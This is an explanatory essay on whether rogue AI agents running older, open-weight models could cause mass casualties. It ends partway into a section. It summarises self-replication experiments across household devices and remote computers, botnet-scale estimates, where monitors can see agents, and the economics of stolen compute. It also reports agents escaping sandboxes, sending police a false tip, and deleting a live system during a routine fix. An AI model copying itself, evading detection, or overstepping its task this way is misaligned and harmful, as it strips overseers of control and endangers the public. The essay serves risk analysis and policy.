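# Could weaker rogue AI agents cause mass casualties without frontier compute?

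## What the question asks: weaker rogue agents and mass casualties

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over many steps. It can write and run code, search the web, send messages and pay for services. Normally, a person or company runs the agent and can stop it.

Suppose several thousand AI agents run on rented servers and ordinary computers with no human operator. For years, they copy themselves to new machines about as fast as people find and delete the old copies. Their models are a year or two older than the best that the large laboratories offer. Could such agents kill thousands of people, or millions? One answer is that they would commit fraud and break into computers but rarely kill anyone. The other is that time, numbers and the steady improvement of publicly available models could enable them to kill many more people.

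### Terms

A rogue agent is an AI agent that runs with no person or organisation in control of it, whether or not it is malicious. Newspapers use the word "rogue" more loosely, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to it as an unhelpful anthropomorphism in coverage of that year's incidents, in which agents escaped their sandboxes (closed-off test environments). The objection is fair for those incidents. An agent that escapes a test is not yet rogue under this definition if its developer can still shut it down.

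A rogue population is a large group of rogue agents, copies or descendants of one another, that persists even when people shut some of them down.

A sub-frontier agent is less capable than the best models of its day. That level rises as the best models improve, so a sub-frontier agent in 2028 may well be stronger than the best model of 2026. The difficulty of killing a thousand people does not rise with it, so an answer that is right one year can be wrong a few years later. The gap between sub-frontier and frontier models may also be small. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, describes open models as "not far behind those of industry". Open models, also called open-weight models, are those whose developers have published the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can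 run and alter them.

Frontier compute means the large datacentre clusters that developers use to train and serve the best models. Agents without it must use rented servers, hijacked machines or ordinary computers, which limits the size and number of models they can run.

### Who directs the agent

People often discuss self-directed agents, agents that someone released, and models that someone uses as a tool as if they were one threat.

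An agent is self-directed when its own pursuit of a goal leads to harm that no person asked for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect loss of control, describes two versions of this. In the first, an agent escapes its original environment and acquires resources. In the second, an institution properly deploys an agent, which then goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example of the second is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025 someone gave it a routine bug to fix, and it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues think that an agent would need abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated to escape, but no new abilities to overreach. However, only an escaped agent could start a rogue population, because the deployed agent stays on its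 owner's machines.

A person with a harmful aim creates a released agent by starting it and deliberately giving up control of it. After that, it differs from other rogue agents only in that a person supplied its aim. There is therefore no need to explain why software would come to pursue killing, but whether the agent could succeed remains open.

When a person uses AI as a tool, the person stays in charge. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion between December 2025 and February 2026 that compromised about 400 million government records. The attacker gave tasks to two commercial models and left them to work out the intermediate steps. The models did a great deal unaided, but the attacker chose the aim and could have called off the operation. A case like this is good evidence of what models can do in an intrusion, but poor evidence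 of what agents would do without a person directing them.

The distinction also changes what a defender can do. Generous and colleagues treat small groups armed with AI and a self-directed rogue AI as separate threats, and note that existing defence doctrine assumes human adversaries. A government may deter a person from releasing an agent by threatening punishment, but that threat can't deter the agent once it has been released.

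### How many deaths

"Catastrophic" has no fixed meaning, so people arguing about AI easily shift between very different death tolls. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, while some wars, genocides, famines and epidemics have killed millions. Here, a mass-casualty event is an attack or campaign that kills at least 1,000 people, and a catastrophe is an event on the scale of a million deaths, unless a source sets another threshold.

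The laws set a far lower threshold. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people.

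New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version. A later amendment replaced it with the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses California's figures of more than fifty people or more than a billion dollars. Accounts of the act that still give 100 describe the repealed version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

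Both laws list the conduct that counts, and the lists are identical:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is mostly a matter of tool use
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, which takes in released agents as well as self-directed ones
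- evading the control of the developer or user.

Weak rogue agents still fit these definitions badly. Both laws require a single incident, so a campaign that killed ten people a month for years would not qualify. Both also require a frontier model, which they define as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because that threshold is fixed, a model above it remains a frontier model in law even after better ones have overtaken it, while a capable model trained with less compute never becomes one. The first version of New York's law also covered smaller models that a developer trains on a frontier model's output at a compute cost of more than $5 million, but the final text does not. California's legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

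Under both laws, information from a model does not count if people could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Researchers make a similar comparison when they discuss marginal uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, beyond what existing tools would allow.

At the other end of the scale, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey, defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The survey, a project of the University of Queensland and MIT, asked 272 people in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and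 revise their ratings. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists policymakers and risk practitioners from large companies among the participants, so press accounts of 272 researchers are slightly inaccurate.

| Text and term | Source | People | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | AGORA | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
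| RAISE Act, first version, "critical harm" | AGORA | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, final version, "catastrophic risk" | New York State Senate | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| Survey, "substantial" | Saeri and colleagues | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Survey, "severe" | Saeri and colleagues | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
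| Survey, "catastrophic" | Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion |

If nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, the panel's average estimate of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks". A financial loss alone would satisfy the definition of catastrophic, so these figures are not the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Neither figure from the panel is specific to rogue agents, strong or weak. The weapons heading covers people who use AI deliberately as a tool, and the capabilities heading combines misuse, misaligned systems and accidents.

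Reassuring statements depend on the threshold just as much. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation. An attack that killed 5,000 people would not contradict that statement.

### Routes to mass death

A biological attack spreads disease, which may take hours, days or weeks to have visible effects and in some cases passes from person to person. A chemical attack poisons the people it reaches, often within seconds or minutes, according to *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026), an explainer on the Brazilian news site Último Segundo. An attack on critical infrastructure cuts off power, water or medical care, and many of its victims would be counted only as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and period. Rogue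 agents could also help humans carry out an attack by providing knowledge, planning or money.

That last route differs from tool use because nobody controls the agent, and the attacker is either working with it or being deceived by it. If the attacker also has an ordinary, obedient model, the rogue agent's marginal uplift is only what it adds to what that model already provides.

### Persistence and capability

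A population of rogue agents can be very hard to remove and still be unable to kill. To last, it needs computers, income or stolen access to keep them running, and enough copies in enough places that people can't delete them all. Killing a thousand people takes different things: materials, equipment, practical skill, and access to the victims or to machines they depend on. Some old computer worms kept spreading for years after their creators stopped maintaining them, without gaining new abilities. Conversely, an agent built on a frontier model might be capable of serious harm but be shut down within an hour of its operator noticing, because it has no other computers to run on.

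In setting its priorities, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, appears to have separated how hard rogue agents are to shut down from how dangerous they are. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of a METR post, its researchers thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue agents. They still gave a specific evaluation threshold for this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptation. These judgements are consistent, since agents that are hard to shut down are not necessarily dangerous, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence of METR's reasons.

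More capable agents may be easier to stop. Bollinger and colleagues regard traffic to the few cloud providers that serve frontier-level models as the most reliable place to detect an agent, and they warn that outsiders can observe much less when an agent runs entirely on local machines. An agent running a smaller open-weight model on its own hardware would therefore be weaker than one calling a commercial frontier model, but harder to find and cut off.

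Persistence still matters to the death toll, because a population of agents that survives for five years can adopt better open-weight models as developers publish them, and can try again after a failure. How much that extra time would help the agents is one of the main points in dispute.

### What has not happened

Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident of the kind they were trying to detect. Reports of agents exceeding their orders have accumulated since. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists models that entered the systems of real organisations from misconfigured test environments, and one that sent police a false tip about a homicide. These are real harms that no one ordered, but none was a killing, and many took place during evaluations.

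There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, independently procured biological materials, run unsupervised laboratory experiments to create a dangerous organism, or released one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026. Lee reported in September that chatbots cannot create a biological weapon autonomously, and cited a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that turning a model's output into a working weapon would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

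No contrary report appears to have surfaced by the start of December 2026. On 29 November, Último Segundo still described biological weapons made with the help of AI as a possible future misuse. It also reported an October warning about human attackers from Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5. He said AI could increase the risk from existing biological weapons or make new ones easier to develop, including for non-state groups.

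People can reasonably differ on how reassuring this clean record is. It covers only a short period, because agents that can work for hours without help are recent. An attempt that stalled early might also have left nothing to report.

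## What agents can run and do without frontier compute

An agent without a large datacentre can't train a strong new model, but it can run one that somebody else has trained, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer passes trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Running the finished model, which is called inference, doesn't change the parameters. The computer uses them to calculate the next token from the text so far.

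Using a finished model doesn't require repeating its training, which takes far more computation than running a single agent. By a common approximation, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. Training therefore takes as much computation as generating 3D tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens, and one agent writing 50 tokens a second would take more than 28,000 years to generate that many.

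### Servers and household devices

The main obstacle to running a model is memory, because the hardware has to hold all of the parameters. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a datacentre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs about 19 of them. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces that to five or six, with some loss of quality. This hardware is far too expensive for most homes, but it fits in one to three servers, while the clusters that train frontier models contain many thousands of processors.

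One server can also run dozens of agents on separate tasks, because its processors can handle many requests at once using a single copy of the parameters. Rogue agents would have to keep paying rent or keep control of machines that belong to someone else, and the owner of a server can switch it off.

Small models, with about 30 billion parameters or fewer, fit on much cheaper devices. At half a byte per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 gigabytes, so it fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer, where it runs at a useful speed. It can run on much weaker hardware if it is split across several devices. Household devices far outnumber datacentre servers, and hardly anyone monitors them.

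An agent that calls a commercial frontier model through a paid or stolen account is a separate case, because it depends on someone else's frontier compute.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap hardware

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the most direct evidence on how little hardware an AI agent needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could set itself up on one ordinary device after another without human help. They ran several separate experiments, and much of the later argument arose because people treated them as one.

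| What the test covered | Model | Hardware | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installing the software that runs a model | Qwen3.5-9B, 9 billion parameters | nine types, from small boards to datacentre processors | worked on eight of the nine |
| Running a model on very cheap devices | Gemma4-26B-A4B, 26 billion parameters | 15 television boxes | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Copying from device to device | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | eight simulated devices, with GLM-5.2 on a separate server | all eight devices in four of five trials |

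The boxes cost about $55 each, and according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* each had between one and four gigabytes of memory. None could hold the whole 26-billion-parameter model, so each held a slice, and every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn. Adding boxes to such a chain increases its memory but not its speed.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reported that, in the copying test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in every trial but one, in which it reached seven. It installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself, because the simulated devices were too small for GLM-5.2. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

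Anthropic also found that copies could improve at a task without further training. The 9-billion-parameter model completed the installation 45% of the time when it started from nothing. The researchers then let each generation of copies leave written notes for the next. The success rate reached 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Centrum.cz gives a range of 61% to 84% for the copies with notes, so 84% looks like the best result rather than the typical one.

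The parameters never changed. Later copies read notes on what earlier ones had worked out. These notes should help with any job that a population does often and can check immediately, such as installing software, which either runs or doesn't. It is less clear that they would help with jobs that the copies rarely attempt, or whose success they can't judge.

### How much work the television boxes could do

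The 15 boxes together produce 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 English words. A commercial service generating 60 tokens a second would produce as much in under ten minutes.

An agent spends most of those tokens on intermediate reasoning, commands and corrections. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours at this speed, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, to install a working copy on a new host. In a day, the cluster could therefore complete about a sixth to a third of one installation.

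An agent this slow could still write a 300-token reply to an email in about 13 minutes, not counting the time to read the message, so it could correspond with people, fill in forms or work through a document overnight. It could not hold a phone conversation or keep up with a defender who was working minute by minute to remove it. A plan that takes months would depend less on the agent's speed and more on whether a model of this size is competent enough to carry it out.

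The television boxes are also near the bottom of the range. A single gaming computer, of the kind included in Zhou and Freeman's installation test, can run the same model many times faster. The 0.39 figure shows that a model can run on almost any hardware, but it is little help in estimating the speed of a population that has found better machines.

Anthropic also estimated the combined output of a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. At 15 devices per copy, such a fleet could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together they would generate about 52,000 tokens a second, which Anthropic put at the equivalent of roughly 40 H100 processors. Centrum.cz reports the 40-processor figure as a maximum. The measured speed overstates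 what a botnet would reach, because the 15 test boxes shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would take longer to pass each token along.

H100s usually come eight to a server, so 40 of them are five servers. Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive for two million devices that somebody would have to infect and keep infected. The devices are a poor way to get computing power, since a population of agents with a modest income could rent the same amount and use it to run a better model faster. Their advantage is that no single company can turn them all off. They could also handle a great many small jobs at once, although each copy would still run at 0.39 tokens a second. Whether that many copies could make up for the weakness of each one is a separate question.

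Tom's Hardware also calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at the fastest installation time in the study, 28 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. That figure adds up the working time of all the copies, which would work in parallel, so the elapsed time would be shorter. Growth from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. If each doubling took as long as one installation by the larger model, that growth would take between 50 and 106 days. This assumes that no copy fails, that nobody removes any, and that finding devices and transferring the files takes no time, so a real population would grow more slowly.

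People would be removing copies in the meantime. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) gives figures for Mirai, an earlier botnet. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice. In 14 days, a population would grow about 26-fold at the shortest doubling time above and about fivefold at the longest. On these rough numbers, removing 92% of the copies would leave the fast population at about twice its original size and the slow one at less than half. The speed of installation therefore matters a good deal to whether such a population could last.

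### What the critics said

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, responded to the copying experiment on the day it was published. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he points out that the experiment used a simulated network with the security deliberately left off, and that the capable model ran on separate servers. He called it interesting engineering, but no evidence yet of AI worms spreading by themselves in the real world. Meta competes with Anthropic, but his facts are not in dispute. Anthropic describes the test as an upper bound on real-world success, because the test made it trivial to gain access to the devices.

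Tom's Hardware raised much the same objection. No small model in this study copied itself from start to finish, and the models that could were too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman also say that models of up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they string them together. Anthropic's summary, quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, is that the floor (the weakest model that can do the job) and the ceiling (the strongest model that the devices can hold) do not yet cross.

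In the Engadget article *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf supports that view, since its operators reached two million devices with no language model on any of them. Conventional malware can also do its work within seconds of reaching a machine it was built for, while an AI model would need days, and Tom's Hardware expects the model's heavy network traffic to give it away. But the model can cope with a machine that nobody planned for, as the result on eight types of hardware suggests.

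A small model copied itself in a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that investigates dangerous AI capabilities, though none did in Anthropic's study. Palisade ran its test earlier and on stronger machines. Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, moved from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, and left a working copy in each country. The Decoder reports that each move took about 50 minutes on average, and that nobody had told the agent the target computers' weaknesses in advance.

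The hardware largely explains the difference from the television boxes, where installation alone would take days. The target computers had graphics processors able to run the model, according to Live in the Future, a website critical of the AI companies' safety policies. They also ran software that a competent administrator would have patched, and the researchers had explicitly told the agents to replicate. So a model small enough for a good home computer can already copy itself between badly defended machines with processors that can run it. Nobody has publicly shown such a model doing this across cheap household devices.

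### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, by the end of 2026 they will be about as capable as GLM-5.2, the large model that passed a simplified test. They say small models that spread by carrying their own parameters with them "may be possible soon after". Reuters went further in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, reporting that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for that date covers only the models' capability.

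The forecast extends a trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still be worse at long sequences of steps, where the small models failed. A higher score also would not make the television boxes faster.

At the start of December 2026, the forecast was still unresolved, with a few weeks left before its deadline. No published test appeared to show a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completing Anthropic's sequence, and La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical in November. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

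### How far behind the frontier "sub-frontier" is

Rogue agents that can't train models have to rely on those that developers publish, so their capability depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute both estimate that lag in months rather than years. The institute's estimate, from July 2026, covers only cyber tasks. The lag may differ on other tasks, because a developer can train an open model heavily on programming, for instance, without making it equally good at planning a laboratory project.

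Palisade's test gives an idea of how quickly a frontier ability can reach weaker models. The success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. By then, a small open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which anyone can download, could also complete the test at least some of the time.

For an agent with server-class hardware, "sub-frontier" therefore means roughly the frontier of some months ago. If a closed model is the first to pass a test of dangerous ability in January, and open-weight models are six months behind on that kind of task, agents on rented servers could have the ability by July. Agents confined to household devices would have to wait longer, until somebody published an equally capable small model. This second wait may also be short, since Anthropic forecasts that small models will catch up with GLM-5.2 within three months of the study.

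Safeguards are harder to enforce once a developer publishes a model's parameters. A company that serves a closed model can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone with a copy of a published model can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the copy back.

This depends on developers continuing to publish strong models and on whether agents can get the hardware to run them. Even when compressed, GLM-5.2 already needs at least five datacentre processors. If the best open-weight models keep growing, agents running on household devices could fall further behind the frontier even if open-weight models as a whole do not.

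## The case that weaker rogue agents would remain a minor threat to life

Much of this view comes from a 2024 exchange about an online essay, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. In it, Segerie (2024) warned that the world was nearing a point after which nobody could remove agents that copy themselves and adapt without human help, and he called for a non-proliferation treaty. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the threat was overrated.

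Ngo expected rogue agents to live at the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find and delete them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police as well. His argument covers only models of roughly human ability or slightly above it. He thought superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, could do all of this, and that the result would be terrible.

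Another reply added an economic argument, and in 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Nobody seems to have defended all of the following steps together, but combined they make a stronger case than any of them alone:

1. Rogue agents have no lawful owner, so they spend much of their effort on keeping their machines and avoiding deletion.
2. They have far less compute than the leading laboratories, so they fall behind.
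3. If they grow, they spend more and become easier to detect, which brings in law enforcement.
4. Lawfully run agents compete for the same work until it pays no more than the compute costs, so rogue agents can't live on it.
5. Killing on a large scale takes access to physical systems, help from people and long concealment, all of which are hard to get.
6. Agents that are poor, hunted and behind the frontier can't get these things while their opponents have better AI.

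Conclusion: short of superintelligence, rogue agents will cause crime and disruption but will remain a minor threat to life.

### Life at the margins

A large population of rogue agents would struggle to hide because of how much it would spend on renting processors. At $1 an hour each, the price assumed in Segerie's essay, 10,000 processors cost about $88 million a year. Ngo compared agents that spend millions on compute to large criminal organisations, which the authorities have many ways to detect. He expected it to be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on compute. Others in the discussion doubted that the spending would be easy to stop, because many sellers ask few questions about who is buying or renting.

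This argument is weaker for a small population. Fifty processors would cost about $440,000 a year, which a modest fraud could cover. They could hold eight to ten compressed copies of GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model in Anthropic's copying test, and each copy could serve dozens of agents. Spending at that level would not stand out. The risk of detection therefore limits the size of a population much more than it limits each agent's ability.

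The claim that rogue agents fall behind has support from people much more worried about AI than Ngo is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that more dangerous plans require more compute, so a loss of control becomes both more likely and more severe as compute increases. If so, agents with little compute should be less dangerous than agents with a lot.

However, Ngo assumed that the agents would have to improve themselves. They could instead download each new open-weight model as it came out, which would keep those with server-class hardware some months behind the frontier instead of letting them fall further behind each year.

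A deliberate slowdown at the laboratories would also narrow the gap, since rogue agents would not comply with it. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue agents too. Critics in the same discussion thought that cutting off the agents might be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories. The critics seem right about small populations of rogue agents, because a few large companies own the biggest clusters but useful smaller processors are spread around the world.

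### Competition for income

The economic argument is that rogue agents would have to compete with companies that run agents lawfully. These companies make a profit, rent more compute, and have their agents do some of the work of setting up further copies. By the time rogue agents could support themselves, the companies would already have customers, contracts and bank accounts.

Suppose an hour of an agent's work sells for *p* and the compute for it costs *c*. As long as *p* is greater than *c*, companies gain by adding agents, which lowers the price of the work or raises the price of compute until the two are about equal. A rogue agent that pays for its compute has the same cost *c*, plus *h* for hiding, moving money and replacing deleted copies, so its profit is *p* − *c* − *h*. Once *p* and *c* are about equal, it loses about *h* on every hour it works.

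This argument was proposed as a reason for more alarm, because lawfully run agents could spread and adapt with no obvious point at which anyone would stop them. It still implies that rogue agents would be few and poor, as long as they earn their money in ordinary markets and pay for their machines.

They may do neither. METR's researchers thought rogue agents could earn significant revenue from existing scam markets, according to PulseAugur. Lawful companies don't compete there, but human criminals with their own obedient models do, and they could drive down the returns from fraud in much the same way.

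Theft of compute is a bigger problem for the argument. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An AI model adapts the worm's attack to each target, and the worm runs the model on machines it has already taken over. The paper puts the attacker's marginal cost for each new infection at zero. In the terms above, the rogue agent no longer pays *c*, but its competitors still do, so the market price stays at about *c*. The agent therefore makes a profit whenever hiding costs less than paying for compute would. An agent that needed money only for compute could do without income.

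Defenders of the minor-threat view can reply that good processors are valuable and that their owners usually notice when someone else uses them. Owners neglect cheap devices, but Anthropic estimates that even two million of these equal only about 40 datacentre processors. This reply is reasonable for now, though it depends on owners continuing to watch their servers and household hardware staying weak. Competition should therefore keep rogue agents out of most lawful work, but it probably can't deprive them of the resources they need to keep running.

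### RAND's study of extinction

The first four premises concern how large and capable a rogue population could become. RAND's May 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines what it would take to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count as extinction.

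They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. In each case, the difficulty was that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

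A pandemic was a more plausible threat, but to cause extinction it would have to reach almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the researchers could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

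The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people would move to places that remained habitable. Much more powerful warming gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise production of several hundred million tonnes and hide it from international monitors. In the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but acknowledged that the part AI might play was unclear. They also noted that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody.

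Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to kill everyone unless it met four requirements. Most of these are much easier to meet, or no longer apply, if the aim is to kill thousands.

| Requirement for extinction, according to RAND | At the level of a mass-casualty event |
| --- | --- |
| An objective of causing extinction | Unnecessary. Some deaths, such as those from a long power cut, need not be intended at all |
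| Control over the key physical systems that create the threat | Still necessary in some form, but on a far smaller scale |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection | Often necessary, but with fewer people and for less time |
| The ability to keep operating without human maintainers | Unnecessary, because society would go on running the power grid and the internet |

The study's second and third rows best support the minor-threat view. A program needs people or machines to carry out physical actions for it, and the people may refuse or call the police. The fourth requirement is probably the furthest from anything current AI can do, but it is not needed even for a catastrophe of a million deaths.

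The disease in Vermeer's example would kill about 8 billion people without causing extinction, some 8,000 times the number killed in a catastrophe as defined here. A finding that AI would struggle to kill the last few hundred thousand people is therefore very weak evidence about whether it could kill a thousand.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study leaves out loss of control. It argues that an AI that had already taken power from humanity would not need to hurry and could use simple means over a very long time. This may be a serious omission for a study of extinction, but it matters less when assessing weak agents, which by assumption have not taken control of anything.

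### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

Ngo's claim was weaker than the numbered conclusion. He was comparing rogue agents with other dangers from AI, particularly the millions of models that companies and governments deploy deliberately, some for very sensitive work. A misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended, could do more damage from inside an important institution than from a hijacked server.

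He compared worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. He also wrote that some people dying would be a very small harm compared with the benefits of AI. His analogy supports giving rogue agents lower priority, but it doesn't show that they would kill few people, since North Korea's weapons could kill a great many.

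The claim that rogue agents will not kill many people therefore rests mostly on the last premise, that agents behind the frontier cannot do serious harm. This is probably true for now. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the finding of that year's International AI Safety Report that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. If the best models were not good enough at these things, weaker ones were not either. But an attack could kill a thousand people without humanity losing control, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

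The premise is much weaker over several years. Open-weight models reach each level of ability some months after the best models do, so the agents' lag only delays an attack, unless people use that time to make an attack harder to carry out.

So the premise is a forecast that defences will improve faster than sub-frontier models do. This is plausible for software. A company can use the best available model to find and fix weaknesses, leaving nothing for a weaker model to exploit. But owners must install the fixes, and many hospitals, small firms and public bodies are slow to do so. Outside software, a fix can take much longer. A better model does not by itself make people less vulnerable to a disease or a poison, and new vaccines or detectors still need testing, factories and distribution.

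*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. It also says that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are relatively small. If that is right, rogue agents would need only a released or stolen copy of such a model.

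Ngo's argument excludes superintelligent agents. If the best models became superintelligent, agents a year behind them could later become superintelligent too, and his argument would no longer cover them.

The minor-threat view requires only that rogue agents be kept weak, not that they be eradicated. But if they did become dangerous, they would be very difficult to remove. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and all risked catastrophic side effects. Governments would be very unlikely to take such measures against agents that only ran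 scams, so those agents could still be running when a more dangerous open-weight model came out.

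## The case that a persistent population could cause a catastrophe

Ngo was replying to an argument by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at an AI safety centre in Paris, about what would happen over time. Segerie expected the first self-copying agents to be "very dumb" and thought people could stop them if the agents disrupted society too much, though he was very unsure how strongly society would respond. He was more worried about later agents that could adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown.

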